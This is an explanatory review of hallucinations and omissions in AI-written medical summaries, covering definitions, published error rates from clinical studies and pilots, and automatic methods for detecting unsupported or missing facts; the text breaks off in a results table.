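# Hallucination in AI-written medical summaries, and what calibration can do about it

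## What counts as a hallucination in a medical summary?

A medical summary condenses a longer account of a patient's care into a text someone else can read quickly. Doctors used to write all their summaries themselves. Many now start from a draft by a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (epocrates, 2026) describes a hospital study of 384 discharges in which physicians used AI-generated text in their final note 57% of the time.

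AI-written medical summaries read fluently, but some of their content has no basis in the patient's record. Researchers call this hallucination. They have proposed several remedies under the name "calibration", but all of these depend on first deciding which statements are errors, and researchers do not fully agree on that.

Medical summaries take several forms. At the end of a hospital stay, a doctor writes a discharge summary, which covers why the patient came in, what the tests showed, what the team did and what should happen next. *CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the primary record guiding medication and follow-up after discharge, so a mistake in it reaches whoever treats the patient next. Patients may also get a version in everyday language. After a consultation, the clinician writes a visit note, often in the SOAP format: Subjective (the patient's account), Objective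 (examination and test findings), Assessment (the diagnosis) and Plan. Software that drafts this note from a recording of the conversation is called an ambient or digital scribe. Radiologists end their report on a scan with an "impression", a few lines for the referring doctor on which findings matter.

A medical summary condenses a source record, such as hospital notes, the transcript of a visit or the findings in a radiology report. This means leaving a lot out. In the 45 rehabilitation sessions in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026), the therapist's note contained about one word for every thirteen spoken.

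Software splits a language model's input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model computes how probable each possible next token is, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the summary is complete. The input, or prompt, contains the source record and written instructions. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt that forbids "any content that isn't specifically mentioned" in the transcript, and forbids linking a condition to a cause unless the physician did so. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, such as hospital notes paired with doctor-written summaries. A reference summary is a human-written summary used as a training target or as the standard for scoring.

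### Faithful to the record, true of the patient

A summary is faithful if the source record supports every statement in it, and true if every statement correctly describes the patient. A summary usually has both properties or neither, but it can have only one. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from news. A model's summary of a BBC article correctly placed a London mayoral election in 2016, although the article never mentioned the year.

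Medical records are incomplete and sometimes wrong. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) had two annotators compare doctor-written patient summaries with one section of the same patient's hospital notes. The annotators found many unsupported statements, but the paper warns against treating these as mistakes. A doctor may know something that nobody documented, that appears elsewhere in the record, or that changed just before discharge. A model has not met the patient, so whatever it adds beyond its input comes from general patterns in its training, and an addition that turns out to be true of this patient is partly luck. Faithfulness also has a practical advantage because a reviewer can check it using only the record.

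A hallucination in a medical summary is a statement that either has no basis in the patient's record (an unsupported addition) or conflicts with a statement in it (a contradiction). An omission is clinically important content in the record that is missing from the summary. Omissions should be counted separately because a summary can be free of hallucinations and still leave out a fact the next doctor needs. Asgari and colleagues also classify an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected, and as minor otherwise.

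Published studies use these terms less consistently. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes medical hallucination as an "umbrella term" whose meaning is still evolving. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* treats inaccuracies and hallucinations as separate categories, whereas the taxonomy in *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review, counts serious omissions as hallucinations. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* defines a hallucination as clinical information that the reference text neither contains nor implies, so a model could be penalized for including a fact that is in the patient's record but missing from the reference.

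### A worked example

The following hospital note and summary are invented.

> (1) A 71-year-old woman came in with three days of cough and breathlessness. (2) The chest X-ray showed pneumonia in the right lung. (3) It also showed a small nodule in the left lung, and the radiologist advised a CT scan within six weeks. (4) She takes metformin twice a day. (5) We gave doxycycline, and her breathing improved by day two. (6) She went home on day four with three more days of doxycycline and her usual metformin.

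A model then drafts five sentences for the patient:

| Summary sentence | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| You came to hospital with a cough and breathlessness, and an X-ray showed pneumonia. | Supported | Sentences 1 and 2 of the note |
| Blood tests confirmed a bacterial infection. | Unsupported | The note mentions no blood tests |
| We gave you doxycycline, an antibiotic, and your breathing improved. | Supported | Sentence 5; that doxycycline is an antibiotic is general knowledge |
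| Please take it for seven more days. | Contradicted | Sentence 6 gives three days |
| Keep taking your metformin for your type 2 diabetes. | Unsupported, read strictly | The note has the metformin but no diabetes |

The summary omits the lung nodule and the CT scan to follow it up. This is arguably the most dangerous of its errors, and checking the five sentences one by one would not reveal it.

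If the ward doctor had mistyped the note and the prescription really ran for seven days, the fourth sentence would be true of the patient but still contradict the record. The last sentence is hard to classify because metformin is a standard diabetes drug, and most doctors reading the note would assume diabetes. The same summary has a hallucination rate of 40% (two of five sentences) if that assumption counts as support, and 60% (three of five) if it doesn't.

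### The datasets

Privacy rules make real patient records hard to share, so much of the research draws on the same few collections.

- *MIMIC-IV-Note* holds 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients at one Boston hospital, stripped of identifying details, along with about 2.3 million radiology reports.
- MIMIC-CXR holds 377,110 chest X-ray images from 227,835 examinations at the same hospital, with the radiologists' reports.
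- ACI-Bench, which Yim, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *ACI-BENCH*, introduced, pairs 207 simulated doctor-patient conversations with visit notes that a computer drafted and medical experts rewrote.
- PriMock, or PriMock57 in full, comes from Papadopoulos Korfiatis, Sarac and colleagues (2022), in *PriMock57*, who recorded 57 mock British primary care consultations between clinicians and actors, with transcripts and the clinicians' own notes.

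### The dispute over clinical inference

Under the strict rule, anything the record does not state is a hallucination, even a conclusion a doctor would readily draw. Many evaluations work roughly this way. Reviewers in the study by Asgari and colleagues labelled every note sentence without evidence in the transcript as hallucinated. The scoring instructions in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) list unsupported causal inferences and diagnoses absent from the input as hallucinations, and also medically false statements.

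The rule has even shaped the data in ACI-Bench. When Yim and colleagues cleaned its notes, annotators marked text that had no basis in the conversation, and software then deleted it. One note recommended an MRI of the right shoulder "to evaluate for a possible rotator cuff tear". The software deleted the quoted reason, which had no basis in the conversation, but kept the recommendation. The annotators left in some unsupported details where deleting them would have damaged the note.

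In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), Shrisvastava, Vachhani and colleagues at Augnito Research argue that this approach mislabels legitimate medical reasoning. In their main example, a patient has burning stomach pain that comes after meals, rises into the chest and wakes him at night, and he has taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months. The doctor orders a test for the bacterium that causes ulcers but never says "peptic ulcer disease". They consider a note that includes this diagnosis in its Assessment to be a good one. Developers who penalise models for such inferences may end up with notes that are technically faithful but clinically incomplete.

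One study sorts claims into five tiers. Direct statements, paraphrases (including brand and generic names for one drug) and reasonable inferences count as supported. Speculation without an inferential basis and outright contradiction count as hallucinated. To see how much the position of that dividing line matters, the researchers had a language model write a SOAP note for each of 100 anonymised transcripts from a range of specialties. An LLM judge (a language model that decides whether statements have support) then checked the notes under two sets of instructions. The first was to flag any information "not directly stated in the conversation". The second was to accept paraphrases, stock clinical phrases and any inference that a trained clinician would draw.

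| Who checked the notes | Mean hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| LLM judge, strict instructions | 35.2% |
| LLM judge, inference allowed | 9.1% |
| Human annotators | 10.4% |

The measured rate fell by almost three quarters while the notes stayed the same, which is a good reason to distrust any hallucination rate reported without its definition. The drop is weaker evidence that clinical inference explains the gap, because the definition was only one of several things that changed. The second judge also received entries from medical terminologies and drug lists. Unlike the first judge, it could look for evidence in all four sections of the note's fact list, and it followed a five-step procedure that used the label "hallucinated" only as a last resort. The paper does not separate these effects.

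The strict judge was also stricter than most defenders of strictness would want. It rejected "nausea without emesis" because the transcript had the word "vomiting", and lisinopril because the patient had used the brand name Zestril. Maynez and colleagues' 2020 definition of hallucination had already excluded paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document. Some unknown share of the 26-point drop therefore comes from synonyms, which are not really in dispute. The similarity between 9.1% and 10.4% is also only partly reassuring, because two checkers can arrive at similar averages while flagging different claims.

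The sample note in Shrisvastava and colleagues' appendix may be the best case for the strict rule. It describes a "54-year-old male", though the transcript gives no age. The patient said he smoked for about fifteen years but never said how much, yet the note gives a "15 pack-year history", which means a pack a day for fifteen years. In the note, pain that "sometimes" wakes him becomes pain "frequently" waking him. The paper's table of claims from this case includes none of these errors. It does list two fabrications, a family history of colorectal cancer and a sulfonamide allergy, but neither is in the printed note. The errors in the note are small, specific and plausible, so a checker who asks only whether a statement is reasonable will tend to accept them.

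The note also suggests a referral to a gastroenterologist and an upper endoscopy if symptoms persist, though the doctor mentioned neither. The lenient judge accepted the referral as standard care, but the paper's safety conditions require the judge to reject any procedure or test that nobody mentioned, which would include the endoscopy. Unlike a translated symptom, an invented plan puts a decision into the chart under the name of a doctor who did not make it.

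The TGA, Australia's medicines and medical devices regulator, draws nearly the same line. Under its guidance, a digital scribe is not a medical device if it only turns a conversation into a written record and adds no clinical content beyond what the health professional explicitly stated. If it suggests diagnoses, treatments or investigations, it probably is a medical device and must meet the requirements for one. *TGA weighs in on AI discussions*, from the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners, quotes a TGA review in which users reported that scribes frequently propose diagnoses or treatments beyond those the clinician had identified.

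Plausible additions can also influence the next reader. In the medical journal JAMA in 2024, Goodman, Yi and Morgan gave an example, reported by EHRIntelligence, in which a chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a dry cough, and the model's summary added "fever". That word might lead a doctor to diagnose pneumonia when they otherwise would not have. Fever is a reasonable guess in a patient with chills, but the next doctor will read it as an observation.

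Maynez and colleagues were willing to let summarisers add background knowledge if it was true, but when they checked the information that news summarisers had added from outside the article, over 90% of it was wrong. Those models were far weaker than current ones, so the figure is a poor guide to error rates today.

Some developers use levels of support instead of a yes-or-no choice. *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, by Abridge, which sells an ambient scribe, sets out five: direct support, reasonable inference, questionable inference, no mention, and contradiction. An inference is reasonable if most clinicians would feel confident drawing it from the transcript alone. Abridge's example is a note that mentions diabetes after a conversation about metformin and blood-sugar monitoring. The company concedes that clinicians may disagree about where reasonable inference ends. Ye and colleagues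 likewise grade diabetes inferred from long-term metformin use as "weak support", one step below explicit evidence.

The metformin case shows why the intermediate grade is useful. Inferring diabetes from a metformin prescription is usually right but occasionally wrong, because doctors also prescribe the drug for polycystic ovary syndrome. If the draft marks the diagnosis as an inference, the clinician who saw the patient can confirm or correct it in seconds. Without the intermediate grade, the inference would either count the same as an invented blood test, under the strict rule, or go unflagged, under the lenient one.

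## How often do the errors occur, and how serious are they?

Published hallucination rates for AI-written medical summaries range from about 1% to more than 40%. Some of that spread comes from differing definitions of hallucination, but much of it comes from the unit of counting. Some researchers report the share of sentences that contain a hallucination, and others report the share of documents. The document rate is usually higher, because a thirty-sentence note counts in full if even one of its sentences contains a hallucination.

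### From sentences to documents

Asgari and colleagues had a 2023 version of GPT-4 write notes from mock primary care consultations, mostly from PriMock. They tried 18 configurations on 25 consultations each, which gave 450 notes with 12,999 sentences. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The doctors marked 191 sentences (1.47%) as hallucinated and judged 84 of those (44%) to be major. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes such notes, which is a reason for some caution, though they published their bad configurations along with the good ones.

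The 450 notes contained 191 hallucinated sentences, or 0.42 per note, and averaged 28.9 sentences each. If each sentence independently had a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, about 35% of notes would contain at least one (1 − 0.9853^28.9). A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that 98.5% of its sentences are free of hallucinations while doctors find one in about a third of notes. At the same sentence rate, a ten-sentence summary would have a 14% chance of containing a hallucination, and a sixty-sentence summary a 59% chance. The same calculation for major hallucinations gives about 17% of notes.

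Errors tend to cluster, so the true share of notes with at least one hallucination is probably a little lower than 35%. One configuration, in which the model first broke the transcript into a list of facts, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations in 25 notes. Calculating that batch separately lowers the estimate to about 31%. The 450 notes also include a batch that clinicians wrote and a batch that began as deliberately faulty notes, so the 1.47% rate doesn't describe any single system. One of the best configurations produced three hallucinations in 25 notes.

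The results in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* look far worse. GPT-4 summarised the doctor's notes from 100 emergency visits at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and doctors training in emergency medicine checked the summaries. They found hallucinations in 42% of the summaries and omissions in 47%. Only 33% had no errors. GPT-3.5, the older model in the comparison, hallucinated in 64% of its summaries, and only 10% had no errors.

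The two studies found similar numbers of hallucinations per document, although their reported rates, 42% and 1.47%, differ nearly thirtyfold because they use different units. In their comments on GPT-4, the reviewers listed 48 hallucinations in 100 summaries, or 0.48 per summary, while Asgari and colleagues found 0.42 per note.

The agreement is partly luck. The emergency summaries were short, with a median of 235 words, so their hallucination rate per sentence was probably higher. The reviewers counted contradictions separately, as "inaccuracies", and adding those 10 errors raises the total to 0.58 per summary. On the other hand, 15 of the 48 hallucinations occurred because software had blanked out identifying details in the notes to protect privacy, and GPT-4 filled in the gaps. That would not happen in a hospital where the model reads the original notes.

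Another 24 of the 48 concerned follow-up care, such as an appointment nobody had arranged or advice on when to return to the emergency department. Much of this advice suited the patient's diagnosis but wasn't in the doctor's note. When the researchers excluded errors involving redactions and follow-up advice, the share of error-free summaries rose from 33% to 47%. Whether follow-up advice should count as an error is the same dispute as over clinical inference. An appropriate warning to come back if a fever develops seems harmless, but a made-up rheumatology appointment could leave a patient waiting for a call.

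### How much harm could they do?

Most errors that clinicians find are minor. In the emergency department study, a senior physician scored each GPT-4 error for the harm it could cause, on a scale from 0 (none) through 4 (permanent harm) to 7 (death). The average was 0.57, and three errors scored 4 or more. In one of these, GPT-4 filled a redacted gap with a diagnosis of vertigo, "likely due to a stroke", when the patient had a migraine. The physician scored this error 6. The other two were omissions, one of a stroke alert and one of a patient's eye pressure measurement.

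Ratings from real clinics show a similar pattern. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports on a two-month trial of a commercial AI scribe at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024. The 31 volunteer physicians rated 356 of the 7,545 notes that the scribe drafted from their visits. They found omissions in 18% of the notes and hallucinations in 11.5%. They also found "accidental inclusions" in 9.3%, where the scribe garbled something that was really said or attributed it to the wrong person. One note listed an anxiety drug that belonged to the patient's spouse.

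The physicians rated the severity of each error from 0 to 5. Nineteen notes (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5, meaning it risked serious harm if left uncorrected. One of these notes included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan. Another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

In this trial, hallucinations were serious more often than omissions were. Nine of the 41 notes with hallucinations (22%) received a 4 or 5 for them, compared with 7 of the 64 with omissions (11%). Asgari and colleagues found a similar gap, with 44% of hallucinations and 17% of omissions rated major. In the emergency department study, however, omissions had a higher average harm score (0.67) than hallucinations (0.42). The most likely reason is that half of the hallucinations in that study were generic follow-up advice.

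A typical omission may be less dangerous than a typical hallucination, but omissions are much more common. In Asgari and colleagues' study, doctors counted 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations, so a hospital that worked only on hallucinations would leave most of the major errors in place.

The location of an error also matters. Among the major hallucinations that Asgari and colleagues recorded, the largest group (21%) was in the Plan, the section that lists what the next clinician should do. Across all severities, 30% of hallucinations were negations, or false denials of a clinically relevant fact, and these also appeared mostly in the Plan. Someone who reads only the note can't easily tell that it contradicts the conversation.

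### Do doctors do better?

Doctors' own summaries have errors too. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison between doctors and a model. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the narrative part of the discharge summary from the notes for 100 UCSF hospital stays of three to six days. Two hospital doctors then checked the model's version and the original physician's version against all of the notes, without knowing which was which.

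| Errors per summary | GPT-4 Turbo | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |

The model made about 60% more errors than the physicians, and most of the extra errors were omissions. The physicians had slightly more hallucinations, but the difference could be due to chance. Some of the physicians' hallucinations may not have been mistakes, because doctors can know things that are not in the notes, as Hegselmann and colleagues cautioned. If inaccuracies also count as hallucinations, the model averaged 1.16 per summary and the physicians averaged 0.96.

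Errors by the model and by physicians were equally harmful on average, at about 1.35 on the same scale from 0 to 7. Because the model made more errors, reviewers gave its summaries a higher overall harm score (0.84 against 0.36 for physicians' summaries), though both scores are below the level for mild, temporary distress. Eleven errors, six by the model and five by physicians, could have caused permanent harm, and ten of the eleven were omissions.

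Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, studied summaries after a human had edited them. The model was part of the hospital's record system at NYU Langone in New York. For each of 100 admissions, a junior doctor had ten minutes to read the record and three minutes to edit each of two summaries, one by the model and one by a physician, without knowing which was which. The editors changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians'. Senior doctors then judged that the edited model summaries were more complete than the edited physician summaries but contained more confabulations, the paper's word for hallucinations. The difference was about one point on a ten-point scale.

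The extra hallucinations remained after human review, which is worrying for anyone who relies on it. In *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, a commentary on the study, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) suggest that ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's record may not be enough to notice subtle errors. They also suggest that a model's draft may lead doctors to sign off on more errors than they would have made themselves. The time limits were artificial, and a doctor who had treated the patient might catch more errors, but a busy doctor might spend less than thirteen minutes.

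Other comparisons give mixed results:

- Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, had GPT-4 and British primary care doctors each summarise 70 simulated patient records in about 100 words. Reviewers noted 11 inaccuracies in the model's summaries and 12 in the doctors'. They labelled only one of these a hallucination. GPT-4 had written that a doctor raised a diabetes drug because the disease was getting worse, when the real reason was that the patient had tolerated the lower dose.
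- Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital, with GPT-4o as the model. Raters scored the two kinds about equally for correctness. Both raters said they would trust the summary in 95.5% of cases for physicians and 85.3% for the model.
- A study in the US Veterans Health Administration compared 11 AI scribes with 18 human note takers on five standardised primary care cases, as HealthDay (2026) reported. The scribes scored as much as 23 points lower on a 50-point quality scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) names thoroughness, organisation and usefulness as particular weaknesses. These scores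 measure overall quality, so they can't be turned into a hallucination rate.

The Dutch raters noted no hallucinations, but this is weak evidence that the summaries were faithful, because the raters had only the two summaries and no access to the full record. Without it, they could not tell a medically plausible hallucination from a fact. The researchers defend the design because primary care doctors usually read summaries in the same way, which makes it a fair test of how trustworthy a summary seems.

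It is also hard to hide which text came from a model. Shemtob and colleagues' raters guessed correctly 89.8% of the time. Williams and colleagues suspect that abbreviations and redactions made some of the physicians' summaries recognizable. Raters who can tell the difference may look harder for errors in one kind of text or forgive more in the other.

Asgari and colleagues describe their best configurations as better than human, based on an earlier study that found about one error and four omissions per human-written note. This comparison is loose because different people did the counting in the two studies. Asgari and colleagues also ran a more useful test, in which clinicians wrote notes from the transcripts and reviewers marked them in the same way as the model's. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions. Williams and colleagues found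 the same pattern in discharge summaries.

### The Stanford pilot

Most of these studies took place outside ordinary care. The 384 discharges in which doctors used AI text 57% of the time came from a pilot at Stanford Health Care, published in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026. The system, MedAgentBrief, ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports that for ten weeks from August 2025, the 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received an email every morning with a draft summary for each of their patients, which they could use, edit or ignore.

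The physicians gave feedback on 100 drafts and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. They thought that 88 could have gone out unedited with no potential for harm, and that 11 had some potential for mild harm. (Stanford University's article gives 21 for mild harm, but that would make 110 drafts in total.) One physician thought a draft was likely to cause moderate harm. It correctly recorded the patient's move from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the treatment course was already complete and that the oral drug was meant to prevent something else. Independent reviewers later decided that this draft posed no risk.

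The 2% figure excludes inaccuracies, which physicians reported separately and which were probably mostly contradictions. If they count as hallucinations, the rate is closer to 20%. Even on the narrow definition, two cases in a hundred are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%.

Voluntary feedback can also miss a lot. Physicians commented on 88 of the 219 drafts they used, but on only 12 of the 165 they did not use. The unused drafts made up 43% of the discharges but only 12% of the feedback. Nobody knows why the physicians didn't use them. Some were probably busy or preferred their own words. But if they tended to skip the bad drafts, the 100 ratings mostly cover the system's better work.

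Physicians giving feedback also compare the draft mainly with what they remember, because few would reread a week of notes to rate an email. April Liang, a Stanford physician and co-author of the paper, found the drafts most helpful for complicated patients she had met shortly before discharge, because they brought up things she had not been fully aware of. One draft mentioned a patient's anaemia, which was not central to the hospital stay but which the primary care team needed to know about. If the draft had left the anaemia out, a doctor who did not know about it could not have reported the omission in the feedback.

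The raters also knew that software had written the drafts, and nobody rated physician-written summaries in the same way, so we cannot tell from the pilot whether 25% is better or worse than usual. There is some direct evidence that the physicians' impressions were unreliable, since they believed the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary, while the record system's logs showed three minutes at best. They may have judged accuracy better than time, but the pilot provides no way to check.

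The Davis trial has some of the same weaknesses. Its physicians were volunteers rating their own visits, and they typically rated 11 notes each although the organisers had asked for 20. But most rated the note on the same day, when the conversation was still fresh in their minds. Taylor also reports that physicians left 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data unchanged. If they were just as likely to leave a note unchanged when it had a serious error, about 0.8% of all notes, or roughly 60 of the 7,545, would have entered the record untouched and with a serious error. Physicians were presumably more likely to edit notes with errors, which would lower that number, but including errors that survived in partly edited notes would raise it.

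### Omissions outnumber hallucinations

Reviewers usually find more omissions than hallucinations, whatever the setting or unit of counting. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) adds written comments from ten physicians in San Diego who tried a tool that summarises a patient's earlier notes.

| Study | Model | Hallucinations | Omissions |
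|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4 | 0.42 per note | 3.8 per note |
| *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* | GPT-4 | 42% of summaries | 47% of summaries |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.23 per summary | 1.75 per summary |
| Taylor | Commercial scribe, 2024 | 11.5% of notes | 18% of notes |
| Stanford University | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% of rated drafts | 25% of rated drafts |
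| Kahl and colleagues | GPT-4 | 5 of 147 comments | 46 of 147 comments |

The notes in Asgari and colleagues' study had nine omissions for every hallucination. The reported rates, 3.45% for omissions and 1.47% for hallucinations, make omissions look only a little over twice as common because the two rates have different denominators. The hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the notes, while the omission rate is a share of the 49,590 sentences in the consultation transcripts, which include much that doesn't belong in a note.

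This is partly because summaries have to be short. The Dutch model's summaries averaged 124 words and the physicians' 204, and raters found the model's more concise but less complete. By contrast, Shemtob and colleagues found that GPT-4's summaries were less likely than the doctors' to omit something important, but more often padded. Raters agreed that the doctors' summaries had no superfluous information in 92% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-4's. A developer can therefore reduce omissions by letting the model write more, but longer summaries take more time to read and have more sentences that could contain hallucinations.

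Omissions are also harder to notice than hallucinations, because nothing in the summary shows that a sentence is missing. Topaz, an outside commentator quoted in The Hospitalist, makes the same point about AI scribes, whose notes still read coherently when something is missing. Busy physicians are therefore likely to underreport omissions more than hallucinations.

*OmitEHR* (November 2026) suggests how large that undercount might be. It introduces software that lists facts a summary may have left out. Two experienced clinicians independently reviewed the ten likeliest candidates for each of 25 model-written summaries of a hospital stay. In 24 of the 25 (96%), both clinicians confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission, with an average of 2.84 per summary. The Stanford physicians, who had no such list, reported omissions in 25% of drafts. The summaries and models differ, so the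 two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but much of the gap is probably due to how hard people looked.

Clinicians also disagree about what counts as an omission. Both reviewers accepted 71 of the 250 candidate omissions, and only one reviewer accepted another 70. Counting omissions that only one doctor accepted could therefore roughly double a summary's omission rate.

### Are newer models better?

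Most of the detailed counts above come from GPT-4 and closely related models, which are now several generations old. Kahl and colleagues' tool used the original March 2023 version of GPT-4, which could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time, including its own output. Sometimes this left room for just two of a patient's notes, so some of the missing information had never reached the model. Current models can read far more at once, so this cause of omissions should largely disappear. The Stanford pilot used a more recent model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it is no longer current either.

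The late-2026 evidence suggests that hallucinations have become less common but omissions persist. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) compared ten models on a benchmark of artificial patient records validated by physicians. Hallucination rates were low for every model and prompt style. But even with the best prompts, the models omitted between 45% and 62% of the relevant findings when summarising a whole patient, and between 47% and 79% when writing for a particular specialty. These percentages are much higher than Asgari and colleagues' 3.45% mainly because the benchmark's denominator includes only relevant findings, while theirs includes everything in the transcript, even greetings and repetition.

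Low hallucination rates on artificial records are encouraging, but they might not hold in hospitals, where records may be messier. Small studies with real patients also leave the true rate uncertain. In *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System*, clinicians found one hallucination in 60 plain-language reports of heart ultrasound scans. The model had wrongly inferred from a minor electrical abnormality that the patient needed a pacemaker. With one case in 60, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to nearly 9%.

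Hallucinations become harder to count as they become rarer. In *CARE* (2026), clinicians marked between 2 and 32 sentences per dataset as hallucinated, and agreed only moderately on which ones. With counts this low, a few disputed sentences can change the measured rate more than a real improvement in the model would.

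## How are the errors detected and counted?

Most of the error rates above come from clinicians who compared summaries with records line by line. That takes too long for developers who want to compare twenty versions of a prompt, so they usually use software to score the summaries. Methods range from counting shared words, which costs almost nothing, to paying two clinicians to read every summary.

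### Word overlap

ROUGE is a family of scores that count the words and word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary. The simplest member, ROUGE-1, counts single words:

- precision = shared words ÷ words in the summary
- recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference
- ROUGE-1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "mild pulmonary edema is unchanged" and a model writes "mild pulmonary edema is improved". The two sentences share four of their five words, so precision, recall and ROUGE-1 are all 0.8, even though the model got the patient's progress wrong. If another model writes "no change in slight lung fluid", it scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference, even though it is faithful. Counting pairs of neighbouring words (ROUGE-2) barely helps, since the false sentence gets 0.75 and the faithful one 0.

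BERTScore compares words by meaning, using the vectors that a language model computes for each word in its context, so "fluid" can get partial credit for "edema". But "improved" can also get partial credit for "unchanged", because the two words appear in similar sentences.

Neither ROUGE nor BERTScore uses the source record. A hallucination that also appears in the reference summary raises the score, and a true statement missing from the reference lowers it. Hegselmann and colleagues show that these scores can mislead. They trained an older model, LED-large, on about 21,000 doctor-written patient summaries and compared it with GPT-4, which received no examples. LED-large scored higher on both ROUGE-1 (46.2 against 41.8 out of 100) and BERTScore (87.5 against 86.4). But when two sixth-year medical students rated 20 summaries from each model, shuffled to hide which model wrote each one, GPT-4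 did significantly better on faithfulness and on all four other qualities they rated.

The likely reason is that the doctors' summaries contained an average of 2.86 statements unsupported by the section of the notes that the models received. LED-large had learned to write like the doctors, including making unsupported statements, and this resemblance raised its automatic scores. The study shows a reversed ranking, but it compared only four systems, too few to give a precise correlation.

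In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), model-written summaries had acceptable scores on standard metrics, but clinicians made different treatment decisions when they worked from the summaries. The paper attributes this mismatch to metrics like ROUGE, which measure overlap in wording and ignore whether the key clinical facts are present.

### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates how likely the premise is to imply the hypothesis, contradict it, or do neither. To score a summary, researchers use the source record as the premise and each summary sentence as a hypothesis. If the record reads "mild pulmonary edema is unchanged", a good entailment model will label "improved" a contradiction and accept "no change in slight lung fluid", which corrects both of ROUGE's mistakes.

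In practice these models are less reliable. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) used one to score 1,800 summaries of clinical trials, averaging the entailment probability across each summary's sentences. One annotator also rated 51 summaries by hand. The best entailment score had a correlation of only 0.304 with those ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. It did worst on unsupported claims, which were also the most common problem in the summaries. The exact figure is uncertain because it is based on one annotator and 51 summaries.

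Older evidence is more favourable. *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (2023) compared a broad set of faithfulness metrics with human annotations of hospital summaries. Even metrics with no exposure to clinical text correlated well with the annotations. However, these metrics relied too heavily on whether a summary copied the notes' wording, so they may penalise a model for paraphrasing. Most worked best when comparing one summary sentence at a time with only the relevant part of the record.

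Entailment models can also look for omissions if the two texts swap places. Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026), in *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, define two rates for summaries of menstrual-health data:

- unfaithfulness = summary claims that the record does not entail ÷ all summary claims
- omission = record entries that the summary does not entail ÷ all record entries

In the pneumonia example from the first section, "the X-ray showed a small nodule in the left lung" does not follow from the model's summary, so the second formula would catch the missing nodule. This formula suits a record with a short list of entries, such as sleep, heart rate and cycle phase, but a hospital record contains thousands of statements, and a good summary should leave most of them out. Ayadi and colleagues warn that their omission test can penalise valid paraphrases and that nobody has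 yet checked their metrics against expert judgement.

### Checking one fact at a time

A long sentence can contain four true facts and one false one, which makes it hard to give the sentence a single label. VeriFact, a system that Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, developed at Stanford, deals with this by splitting the text:

1. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, rewrites the summary as simple claims with one statement each. It does the same with every note in the patient's record.
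2. For each claim, a search finds up to 50 of the most relevant facts in the record.
3. The same language model then acts as an LLM judge and labels the claim "Supported", "Not Supported" (contradicted or only partly supported) or "Not Addressed" (absent from the record).

In one example, a summary stated that a patient "was intubated due to worsening septic shock". The search found nursing notes saying that the team had intubated the patient for a procedure, so the judge answered "Not Supported".

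To test the system, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling statements from doctor-written and model-written hospital summaries for 100 patients. Three clinicians labelled each statement and the majority decided, with further reviewers where all three disagreed. The preprint covers 13,290 statements. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, released the final set of 13,070. The preprint gives these results for model-written summaries:

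| Unit | VeriFact and the clinicians' consensus | One clinician and another |
|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |
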